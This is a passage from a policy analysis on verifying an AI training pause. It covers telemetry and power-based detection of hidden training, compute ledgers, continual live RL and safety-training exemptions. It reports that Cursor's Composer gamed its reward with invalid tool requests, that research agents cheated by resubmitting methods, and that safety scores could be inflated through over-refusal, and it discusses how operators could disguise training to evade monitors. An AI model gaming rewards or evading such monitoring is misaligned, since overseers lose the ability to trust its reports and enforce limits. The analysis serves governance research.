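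RL also requires less frequent communication between chips. In pretraining, the chips have to combine their results at every step, often about once a second. Chips that generate rollouts can work separately and need new weights only after an update. This matters for one of the more promising monitoring ideas in Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is to restrict the data passing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The connection would carry enough data for text but not for the updates that large-scale training exchanges. Rollouts are mostly text, so this limit would hinder generating them much less than it would hinder pretraining.

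RL differs from serving in ways that show up in a developer's software logs. As Gholipour and colleagues explain, the training system controls when tasks arrive, the same tasks recur, and the weights keep changing. The system also has to store the probability of each generated token for the weight update. An auditor with trustworthy logs could use these differences to recognise RL, but a power meter might register little of them.

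### Tests of workload monitoring

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. In each of five rounds, they disguised training in new ways, then retrained the classifier to catch it. The method doesn't expose a model's weights or data, but it works only if the operator can't falsify the readings.

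An auditor can avoid relying on the operator's readings by attaching a separate sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training stood out mainly because of the weight update, which causes a brief dip in power. The auditor needs physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site.

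Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the detector only on work the operator had declared. The detector flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of hidden training.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a method for detecting training from a facility's total power draw. In a large synchronised run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their detector tracks this rhythm as it drifts. They tested it only on simulated data.

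| Test | Hardware | Training without disguise | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together | 98.2% overall accuracy | 43–87% detected when the operator knew an earlier classifier's design |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | One H200 | 97% overall accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson, comparison with declared work | One H200, one model with 168 million parameters | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9%, but without the disguise that the first two studies found hardest |
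| Kimpson and colleagues, facility power | Simulated datacentre | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of runs over a full day |

Even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms across a large fleet of chips. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If 10,000 chips were all serving customers, their classifier would wrongly flag about 300 at any moment. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 an hour, though one alarm is far too few for a reliable estimate. Auditors could respond only when many chips raise alarms at once, but this would detect large training runs better than small ones.

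In both classification studies, the hardest training to detect mixed small weight updates with a lot of inference. Ordinary RL has a similar mixture when the same chips run both the inference and the weight updates. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training cut its speed by 28–69%, partly because some disguises added inference that didn't improve the model. In RL, the inference is part of the training, so it isn't wasted. The published detection rates may therefore overstate how reliably RL can be detected.

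RL has to update the weights on some chips, and the detectors might well find those chips. It would be harder to determine how much of the generation on other chips belonged to the run. Kimpson's method has another problem under a pause that permits some RL, because rollouts would be among the declared workloads. If rollouts looked like serving, the detector could accept both without showing how much of each took place.

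Kimpson also found that the recordings of declared work have to cover all of it and include nothing else. When the recordings left out the stage in which a model reads a prompt, the detector flagged all work of that kind. That mistake is easy to notice. But if an operator trains a model while the auditor is making the recordings, the detector can later miss hidden training. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recordings and occasionally run known training to check that the detector flags it. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training.

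### From large pretraining runs to small permitted ones

Scher and Thiergart focused their report on pretraining because its scale is sometimes a proxy for risk, because existing policy relied on it, and because this focus let them divide verification into clear parts. They thought an ideal agreement might instead require developers to show that a project was safe, but they considered the science for doing so too undeveloped to plan around. Writing in November 2024, two months after the first reasoning models appeared, they noted that future agreements might need to focus on inference or post-training.

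The idea of "compute accounting" can be adapted to permitted fine-tuning. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and outsiders check it, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator then shows that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for it to have broken the agreement.

The accounts have to be much more precise for fine-tuning than for pretraining. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, and in training it might average 40% of that. A run of 10²³ FLOP therefore takes

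10²³ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 70,000 chip-hours.

A fine-tuning run that takes roughly three days on 1,000 chips uses about 70,000 chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in some American state laws, would take 70 million. A register that can rule out the larger run may be a thousand times too coarse to rule out the smaller one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing international agreements. Five include reports of compute use, but only three include rerunning declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks on chip activity would let permitted work continue. Without such checks, inspectors might have to switch off the chips.

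### An auditor's ledger

Suppose a product team has permission to train a model with 100 billion active parameters by RL, using 10²³ FLOP. By the formula given earlier, a quarter of that goes on generating rollouts. Generation is often limited by the speed of memory rather than arithmetic, so suppose the chips average only 10% of their peak while generating and 40% while updating the weights. The run then takes about 122,000 chip-hours, or five days on 1,000 chips. Its entry in the ledger might look like this:

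| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Teach a customer-support model to use a new order database |
| Starting model | Digital fingerprint of the frozen weights |
| Chip-hours | 70,000 for generation, 52,000 for weight updates |
| Rollouts | 12.5 million, averaging 10,000 tokens; none discarded |
| Resulting model | Fingerprint of the final weights, with the results of its capability tests |

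The auditor can check these figures against one another. Generating and training on 12.5 million rollouts of that length should take about 10²³ FLOP. If the team reported the same chip-hours but only 3 million rollouts, it would have to explain what else it had used the chips for.

The auditor can also rerun a sample of training steps. For each step, the developer supplies the weights before and after the update and the rollouts used in it. Repeating 1% of this run, including generation, would take about 1,200 chip-hours. The results may not match exactly. Gholipour and colleagues note that two pieces of software can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. Some systems also train on rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. *RollVerify* resumes unfinished rollouts after an update, so a single rollout can contain parts generated by two versions.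 The ledger would have to record which version generated each part, and the auditor would have to agree in advance on how large a mismatch to tolerate.

To find runs missing from the ledger, the auditor has to account for the whole fleet of chips, because checking individual entries won't reveal them. The figures below are an invented example for 10,000 chips over 30 days.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
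| Serving customers | 5,000,000 |
| Evaluations and other research | 1,100,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 780,000 |
| Permitted fine-tuning and RL | 250,000 |
| Unexplained | 70,000 |
| Total available | 7,200,000 |

These accounts cover 99% of the available time, but the missing 1% is enough for a run of 10²³ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. A developer could also hide a run of that size by misreporting 1.4% of its serving time. The auditor should therefore compare the tokens that the serving chips generated with the tokens that customers received. This comparison is harder when the developer's own staff and agents use the model, because there may be no bill or outside recipient to check against.

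Power readings can support these accounts but can't replace them. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note that the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so the same power reading can correspond to very different amounts of computation. Using measurements on A100 chips, they calculated that a power record might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.

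Kimpson and colleagues reduced the uncertainty to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, which let the auditor rerun the declared work. That is a large improvement, but if the same percentage held for 10,000 H100 chips, the uncertainty would still amount to 10²³ FLOP in about two days.

The fleet total also has to include chips that the company rents or operates through affiliates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Even a perfectly balanced ledger would not show training on chips left out of it, so an auditor would also need rental contracts and payment records.

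### What this would ask of a product team

For a run as large as the example, record-keeping should be a small part of the work. The 12.5 million rollouts contain 125 billion tokens, which take about half a terabyte at four bytes each. A copy of the weights takes another 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The auditor would need several copies to check different steps, along with data on the training algorithm's state, but a company with thousands of chips can store this easily. The team's main new tasks would be to declare a purpose beforehand, preserve the evidence and answer questions about discrepancies.

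Small runs are more of a burden to report because a team may do hundreds of them. The fine-tuning in the s1 paper took about seven chip-hours, so filling out a detailed form for each run like it could take longer than the training. A team could instead group its small runs into a weekly entry, with their total chip-hours and the final versions of the models.

The auditor shouldn't ignore small runs entirely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half needed less than the capacity of eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is about 700 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed. A ledger that recorded such work only as a weekly total would limit how much a developer did but reveal little about what the developer had learned.

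If auditors used Kimpson's method, the product team would also have to help them record new kinds of declared work. Recordings from a single day were not enough, since a detector based on a few minutes of serving flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A team that frequently changes its models or serving software might need new recordings often. Kimpson did not test how the effort grows when a company serves many models.

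Waiting for permission could burden the team more than keeping records. Scher lists advance registration of research plans, record-keeping with disclosure on request, and full-time auditors inside AI companies as possible safeguards. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. An on-site auditor could settle a routine question the same day, while an outside agency might delay an urgent bug fix for weeks.

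Many permitted runs could start as soon as the team had registered them and be audited afterwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares reviews of compute logs to tax audits, which also examine records after the fact. A late tax payment can correct an earlier mistake, but a developer can't undo what it has learned from a forbidden run. The auditor could still require the developer to withdraw the resulting model, if the ledger identified every later model built from it.

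## Deployed models that keep learning from use

An auditor's ledger works best when training comes in separate runs, each with a start, an end and a declared purpose. Some products are no longer trained that way. Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Each update would fit under almost any limit on a single run, but at that pace a developer would make more than 1,700 a year. A pause that permits such updates therefore has to limit their combined effect.

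### Four kinds of continual learning

People use "continual learning" for several practices: keeping notes outside the model, retraining it periodically on user data, running RL on data from live use every few hours, and changing the weights while the model works.

A deployed system can learn from use without further training by keeping notes. After each task, it saves what it learned as text, which it looks up when a similar task arrives. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated requests to a bank, each of which an agent attempted four times. With or without notes, the agent could search about 700 policy documents. Mistral Large's success rate with notes was 1.6 times its rate without them when the agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after a failure. Those corrections raised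 Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better when given the other's notes.

All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The agent also received the same requests again, so the corrections nearly gave it the answers. The result from success and failure alone is better evidence of learning. A pause on training would allow all of this, but enforcing a capability limit would require testing the model together with its notes. The notes could also become training data later. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that extracts lessons from a model's use, trains them into the weights and redeploys the model to collect better ones. A company could stockpile such lessons during a pause.

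Periodic retraining on user data is ordinary fine-tuning, and each run can be counted under a pause. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' replies to its answers. The method compares the model's original answer with what the model would have written had it already seen the reply, and trains the model towards the latter. Training on real conversations this way improved alignment and instruction-following without degrading other capabilities. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) cautions that a single message may not reliably justify a lasting change, or may justify one only for certain tasks.

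Frequent RL from live use also consists of runs that can be counted under a pause, but the runs are short and very numerous. An outside company could carry them out. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a prototype service that collects attempts from any agent with a standard chat interface and updates the weights in the background, so a register of training would have to include such services as well as developers.

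Methods that change weights during use are the hardest to classify. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Google's Nested Learning, in which some parts of a model adapt quickly to the immediate context, others change more slowly, and the deep layers stay mostly fixed. In Google's tests, a prototype called Hope predicted text better than a standard model. The weights change, as in training, but there is no separate training run to count, and the compute is part of serving the user. A pause could count only weight changes that last beyond the conversation, since temporary ones work much like notes.

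### Cursor's live updates

Cursor first used live RL for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

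0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The method needs data from the current version of the model, which meant that Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could take the next training step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the benefit therefore came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Any sensible capability limit should permit this kind of improvement.

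Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version through its own tests and releases it if they show no significant regression.

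In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not say how many updates produced these gains or how uncertain they are, so we can't work out the gain per update. The measures also don't distinguish greater ability from a better interaction style or faster responses.

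Rewards from live use can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward both times. If a pause had begun before either correction, the company would have needed permission for more RL or would have had to return to an older version.

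### What the laboratories plan

Cursor's practice was unusual when it started. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and gave users a new model only every few months. Those providers have a strong incentive to change. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, says inference takes 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute and calls it a waste that inference does so little to improve the model.

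In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on a single model that learns on the job, and that it had a "good chance" of succeeding within a year or two. He also thought that existing training, plus what a model can learn from a long prompt, might be enough for most purposes. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In September, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, still treated continual learning as unsolved in a discussion published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

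The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the same discussion, reports that Charlie O'Neill of the training company Baseten had seen this with both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation after hundreds of small updates. He said RL changes the weights less, so it preserves more general ability but adds little new knowledge. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes Rich Sutton, one of the founders of RL, as calling forgetting "totally curable". If he is right, far more products could learn this way, and there would be many more updates to count under a pause.

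### How small updates add up

Cursor has not published the compute for one live update. If each update uses 5 billion tokens and the model has 32 billion active parameters, as Kimi K2.5 does, the earlier formula gives 8 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁹ = 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per update. The table assumes one update every five hours.

| Period | Updates | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 1 | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
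| 16 days | 78 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Six weeks | 202 | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| One year | 1,752 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

Under a limit of 10²³ FLOP per run, every update would be legal, since each uses little more than 1% of that. Their combined compute would exceed the limit in just over two weeks, and after a year it would reach about three quarters of the compute estimated earlier for pretraining Kimi K2.5.

Capability gains can escape notice in the same way. The frontier advances about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. A developer could match that pace with 1,752 updates a year that each added 0.008 points, a gain too small for any test to distinguish from zero. An auditor who compared each version only with the one before would approve all of them.

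In practice, the gains probably won't add up so simply. 张 reports Millidge's view that a base model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why developers return to pretraining. But he gave no figure for when this happens, and Cursor was still getting large gains from the same Kimi checkpoint with Composer 2.5, so a regulator couldn't count on saturation to keep the total gain small.

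The ledger's comparison of tokens generated with tokens delivered also cannot detect live RL, because the answers sent to customers are the rollouts, so the two totals match. The only extra compute is for the weight update, which is three quarters of the figures in the table. The auditor could still detect the training by taking a digital fingerprint of the deployed weights every day.

### Three possible remedies

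**A cumulative budget** would add up all training since a fixed starting model. With a budget of 10²³ FLOP for six months, the product in the example could have 78 updates, or one every 56 hours instead of every five hours. Jackson and colleagues found that live feedback is noisy and needs large batches, so the developer could not fit in many more updates by using less data for each. Users would wait longer for improvements, and the developer would have to reserve some of the budget for urgent fixes such as the one for broken tool requests. Updates that failed the release tests should also count, or the developer could train many candidates and count only the best one against the budget.

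The budget would have to account for a model splitting into several versions. Cursor, for example, is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If 1,000 customers each had a version with its own budget of 10²³ FLOP, the total could reach 10²⁶ FLOP even though no version exceeded 10²³. That seems acceptable as long as the versions stay separate. If the developer later combined them or distilled them into one model, it should have to add their training compute together.

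Even a strict budget is a weak guide to capability, since the mathematics run that improved a model's results on BoxNet used less compute than three of these updates. Methods that condense the data would make compute an even weaker guide. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) updates a model with a handful of examples that carry the training signal of everything it has seen. Its tests covered only text classification, but if the method worked for general assistants, a very small update could have the same effect as a large one.

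**A frozen reference version** lets the auditor measure capability directly by repeating the paired comparison with the starting model at intervals. At the frontier's recent pace, a model would gain about 1.2 index points between monthly checks, or 3.5 between quarterly ones. A live product could keep updating every five hours between checks. Cursor already tests every version before release, so the added work would be modest.

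The larger drawback is that if a version failed, the developer would have to return to the last version that passed, and customers would lose up to a month of improvements, including bug fixes. The periodic comparison should also include refusals of harmful requests, because small losses accumulate there too. If the release tests can't detect a drop of less than one point, ten updates that each lose half a point will lower the score by five points without the tests detecting it.

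Some products already have fixed versions for customers who want stability. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic treats a model's full identifier as a frozen snapshot, while OpenAI can change the model behind some of its product names. But Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 less than a year after releasing it, so an auditor's copy would have to outlast the commercial one. Models that change during use are harder to audit because each user may have a different version. The auditor could test a sample of these versions, or the developer could reset them all regularly, but then users would lose what their versions had learned.

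**A ban on training on customer data** would be simpler to state and would end Cursor's live RL. AI Futures Project proposes such a ban and suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce it if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

Cursor could keep training Composer in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues say the user is the hardest part to simulate. The published gains from live feedback are modest, so the immediate loss might be small. It would be greater for products whose success depends on people's preferences, and a company that doesn't train on customer data would lose nothing. The ban also wouldn't limit the total amount of training, since a developer could read customers' complaints, write practice tasks about the same problems and train on those instead.

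## Whether safety training can be exempted

Developers use fine-tuning and RL to correct unsafe behaviour as well as to improve products, so a ban on frontier training would stop some of the work that a pause is meant to make time for. An exemption for safety training would avoid this if an auditor could tell which training qualified. In published experiments, training against particular faults has done little to improve general capability and has often reduced it somewhat. But developers use the same methods for safety and capability, sometimes in the same run, and many common safety tests partly measure capability.

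### The case for an exemption

People usually want a pause to gain time to make models safer. Anthropic planned to use its November delay partly to improve alignment, and in August OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. AI Futures Project points out that some safety research needs a lot of compute. A pause would free up compute that developers had meant for other training.

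Models already in use also need repairs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably after the Hugging Face break-in. If attackers found a way around those refusals during a pause, OpenAI could add a filter without any training, but the model would still comply with harmful requests that got past the filter.

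Some alignment methods are training methods. A researcher who thinks a new reward will make models more honest has to train a model with it to find out. Experiments on small models can answer part of the question, but small models may not have the faults that appear in frontier models.

### The case against

Training that makes a model safer can also make it more useful. A model that follows instructions closely is less likely to do something its user didn't want, and is also a better product. In August, OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques across more stages of its frontier RL runs. This included improving reward models so they detect unsafe behaviour, and discouraging models from exploiting weaknesses in graders. A grader that is harder to fool should also make RL on ordinary tasks more productive.

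The safety label is also easy to misuse. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how capability research ends up being treated as safety research. People assume that work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is safety work, companies report flattering safety scores to improve their image, and researchers describe their projects in terms of safety to win grants. A pause would add a stronger incentive, because whether a developer could train at all would depend on the label.

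### How far safety scores track capability

An exemption could require a developer to show that a run improved a safety score. Ren and colleagues tested how closely such scores follow general capability. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were the same, and −100% would mean one was the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

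| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids social stereotypes | −37.3% |
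| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks in the first three rows look much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They tentatively suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics track capability, while tests of how it behaves often don't, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

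A correlation across models doesn't show what a particular training run will do. More capable models may avoid misconceptions because they know more, but training a model to avoid misconceptions won't necessarily make it better at mathematics. If safety training were exempt, a developer could make a model more capable in general and use the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score to present the run as safety training.

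The choice of metric can create the same problem within a single subject. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If training makes it right 90% of the time and it reports 90% confidence, the score falls to 0.09. Lower is better, so the model seems better calibrated, although its calibration was already perfect and only its accuracy improved. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

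Later studies found that some safety scores correlate with general capability and others barely do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents' tendency towards unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The benchmark's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation of just 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models, so a regulator shouldn't rely on correlations from a handful of models.

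Wang and colleagues calculated that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. A developer could therefore improve this score with training that made the model neither safer nor more capable.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. If an exemption for safety training relied on that score, a developer might be able to report progress on bias after training only reasoning.

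### What safety training does to capability

Experiments that train a single model give more direct evidence. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied reasoning training followed by safety training. The reasoning stage made the model better at reasoning but less safe. The safety stage restored its safety and cost it some of its reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as that loss:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it,

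or zero if the score did not fall.

These results support an exemption, because a developer is unlikely to choose refusal training as a covert way to improve reasoning. They also show that training for one purpose can change a model's behaviour in other areas. If a pause let product teams run some RL on reasoning tasks but forbade safety training, deployed models could become less safe during the pause.

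Researchers are trying to eliminate the tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) claims to avoid it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* fine-tunes a model to reason about safety, selects examples of moderate difficulty and then runs RL with verifiable rewards. Developers train reasoning models in much the same way, but with different tasks and rewards.

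A developer could also protect a model's reasoning by mixing mathematics problems into the safety data. This might raise the model's reasoning ability above its starting level, so an auditor would still need to run the before-and-after tests described earlier.

### Ten faults and an automated repair process

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a study with Anthropic on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. The agents could not copy the outputs of a stronger model, and most of their methods trained the model on its own answers, selected or corrected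 by rules.

In the best method for reducing deception, the agent asked the model neutral questions and recorded its answers. It then trained the model to give the same answers under pressure to lie, and to correct false statements planted in the prompt. The dataset had at most about 2,600 examples. The method closed 82% of the gap between the model's score before this training and a perfect score.

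For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The effect on capability was uneven:

- **General knowledge (MMLU):** scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten faults.
- **School mathematics (GSM8K):** scores stayed level or rose for seven, but fell by 10 points after the training against reward hacking.
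- **Following precise instructions (IFEval):** scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced capability, but with 200 or 300 questions per test, they could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. They also tested only for losses, while enforcing a pause would require testing for gains. A test of the same size and design could miss an equally large gain.

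Fixing one fault in a model can change its other behavior. One agent warned in its write-up that a model trained to ignore pressure added to a question may learn to ignore legitimate instructions added in the same place. In another experiment, the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. They closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but results on two related benchmarks changed by −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap. When agents worked on all ten faults together in a model with 32 billion parameters, 135 of the 340 versions they tested became somewhat more likely to help with harmful tasks.

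The easiest way to make the model look safer was to have it refuse more requests. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.0 on the combined safety measure, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version scored 21.6. An exemption that rewarded only safety scores would encourage developers to train models that refuse too much, and customers would get a worse product.

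Chen and colleagues also tried the process on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. The test covered only the ten chosen faults, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive RL on other tasks. This matters because developers would probably resume such RL as soon as a pause ended.

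This kind of work may need little compute. If all 1,601 methods in the study had used their full half hour, training would have taken about 800 chip-hours, or a little over 10²¹ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. The search on the 32-billion-parameter model had 96 chips for a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours. Both are well below the 70,000 chip-hours of a 10²³ FLOP run, so they might not need a safety exemption under a pause with a limit at that level. The exemption matters more if a pause forbids all training of frontier models or counts the compute from a model's earlier training toward the limit.

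More safety research will not necessarily make models safer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues lowered this risk by choosing faults that existing tests can measure, but many important alignment problems have no such tests.

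### Exemptions by purpose, method or measured effect

An exemption **by purpose** would cover any run that a developer carries out to make a model safer. It is simple to state and would let urgent fixes start quickly, but it could cover almost any of OpenAI's frontier RL runs, which now mix safety and capability training as DeepSeek's second RL stage did. Requiring developers to separate safety training from capability training would make auditing easier, but it might make the safety training less effective, since OpenAI wants to shape behaviour throughout the run.

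An exemption **by method** would list the permitted techniques. This suits a few narrow repairs, such as fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, but it suits research badly. When Chen and colleagues repeated their sycophancy experiment with only supervised fine-tuning allowed, the best method closed 6% of the gap to a perfect score. The best method closed 18.7% when agents could also train the model to stay close to the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% when they could use any technique. A list limited to supervised fine-tuning would therefore have excluded most of the improvement. A list that included RL and preference training would permit the methods that developers use to raise capability.

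The study offers a useful procedure for registering exempt work. Before training, each agent wrote a description of its method that it could not change later, and a separate AI monitor compared the description with the code. The researchers still found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance, so an auditor would need to limit or record repeat tests.

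An exemption **by measured effect** would allow a run if the paired tests described earlier showed that the finished model's capability was within an agreed margin of the starting model's. Auditors wouldn't need to decide whether the run counted as safety training. Most of the repairs in Chen and colleagues' study would probably pass a sufficiently precise test. Training a model to stop cheating might not pass, because of the scoring problem.

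Capability tests also miss what a company learns from the work. A team might develop a much better reward model while training a small model to be honest. The small model would pass the tests, and the company could use the reward model in its next frontier RL run.

### A published share of compute

AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results and code, or donate that compute to outside AI safety non-profits. Regulators would then not have to separate safety from capability research, which the group thinks would be difficult because companies know more than regulators and most projects mix the two. Publication would reduce the incentive to cheat, because a company that used this compute to advance capability would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

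The proposal would work in stages:

1. The minimum starts at a low level, such as 5% of a company's compute. AI Futures Project wants it low enough to be acceptable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability.
2. Companies publish the results of all work done with this compute, and all the code except for categories approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
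3. Researchers can ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in particular cases. The auditors see the complete records and make sure that companies publish any progress on capability.
4. The government adjusts the rules until the work produces safety progress without too much capability progress, then raises the minimum, for example to 25%.

AI Futures Project designed the safety share for a slowdown in which companies would also have to devote much of their compute to customers and could still do some capability research. It says that including a safety share in a complete pause would be more complicated, because safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, but still desirable. In a pause, the share would work as an exemption that let companies continue training for published safety research.

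The main drawback AI Futures Project acknowledges is that publication could make the research less useful. Companies may not want to use their production code and best algorithms in experiments they have to publish, so safety researchers might work on systems that differ from the ones that matter. Allowing more secrecy would help but weaken the incentive not to do capability research. The group is unsure where to set the balance and recommends trying a minimum of 5 to 20% to work out the details.

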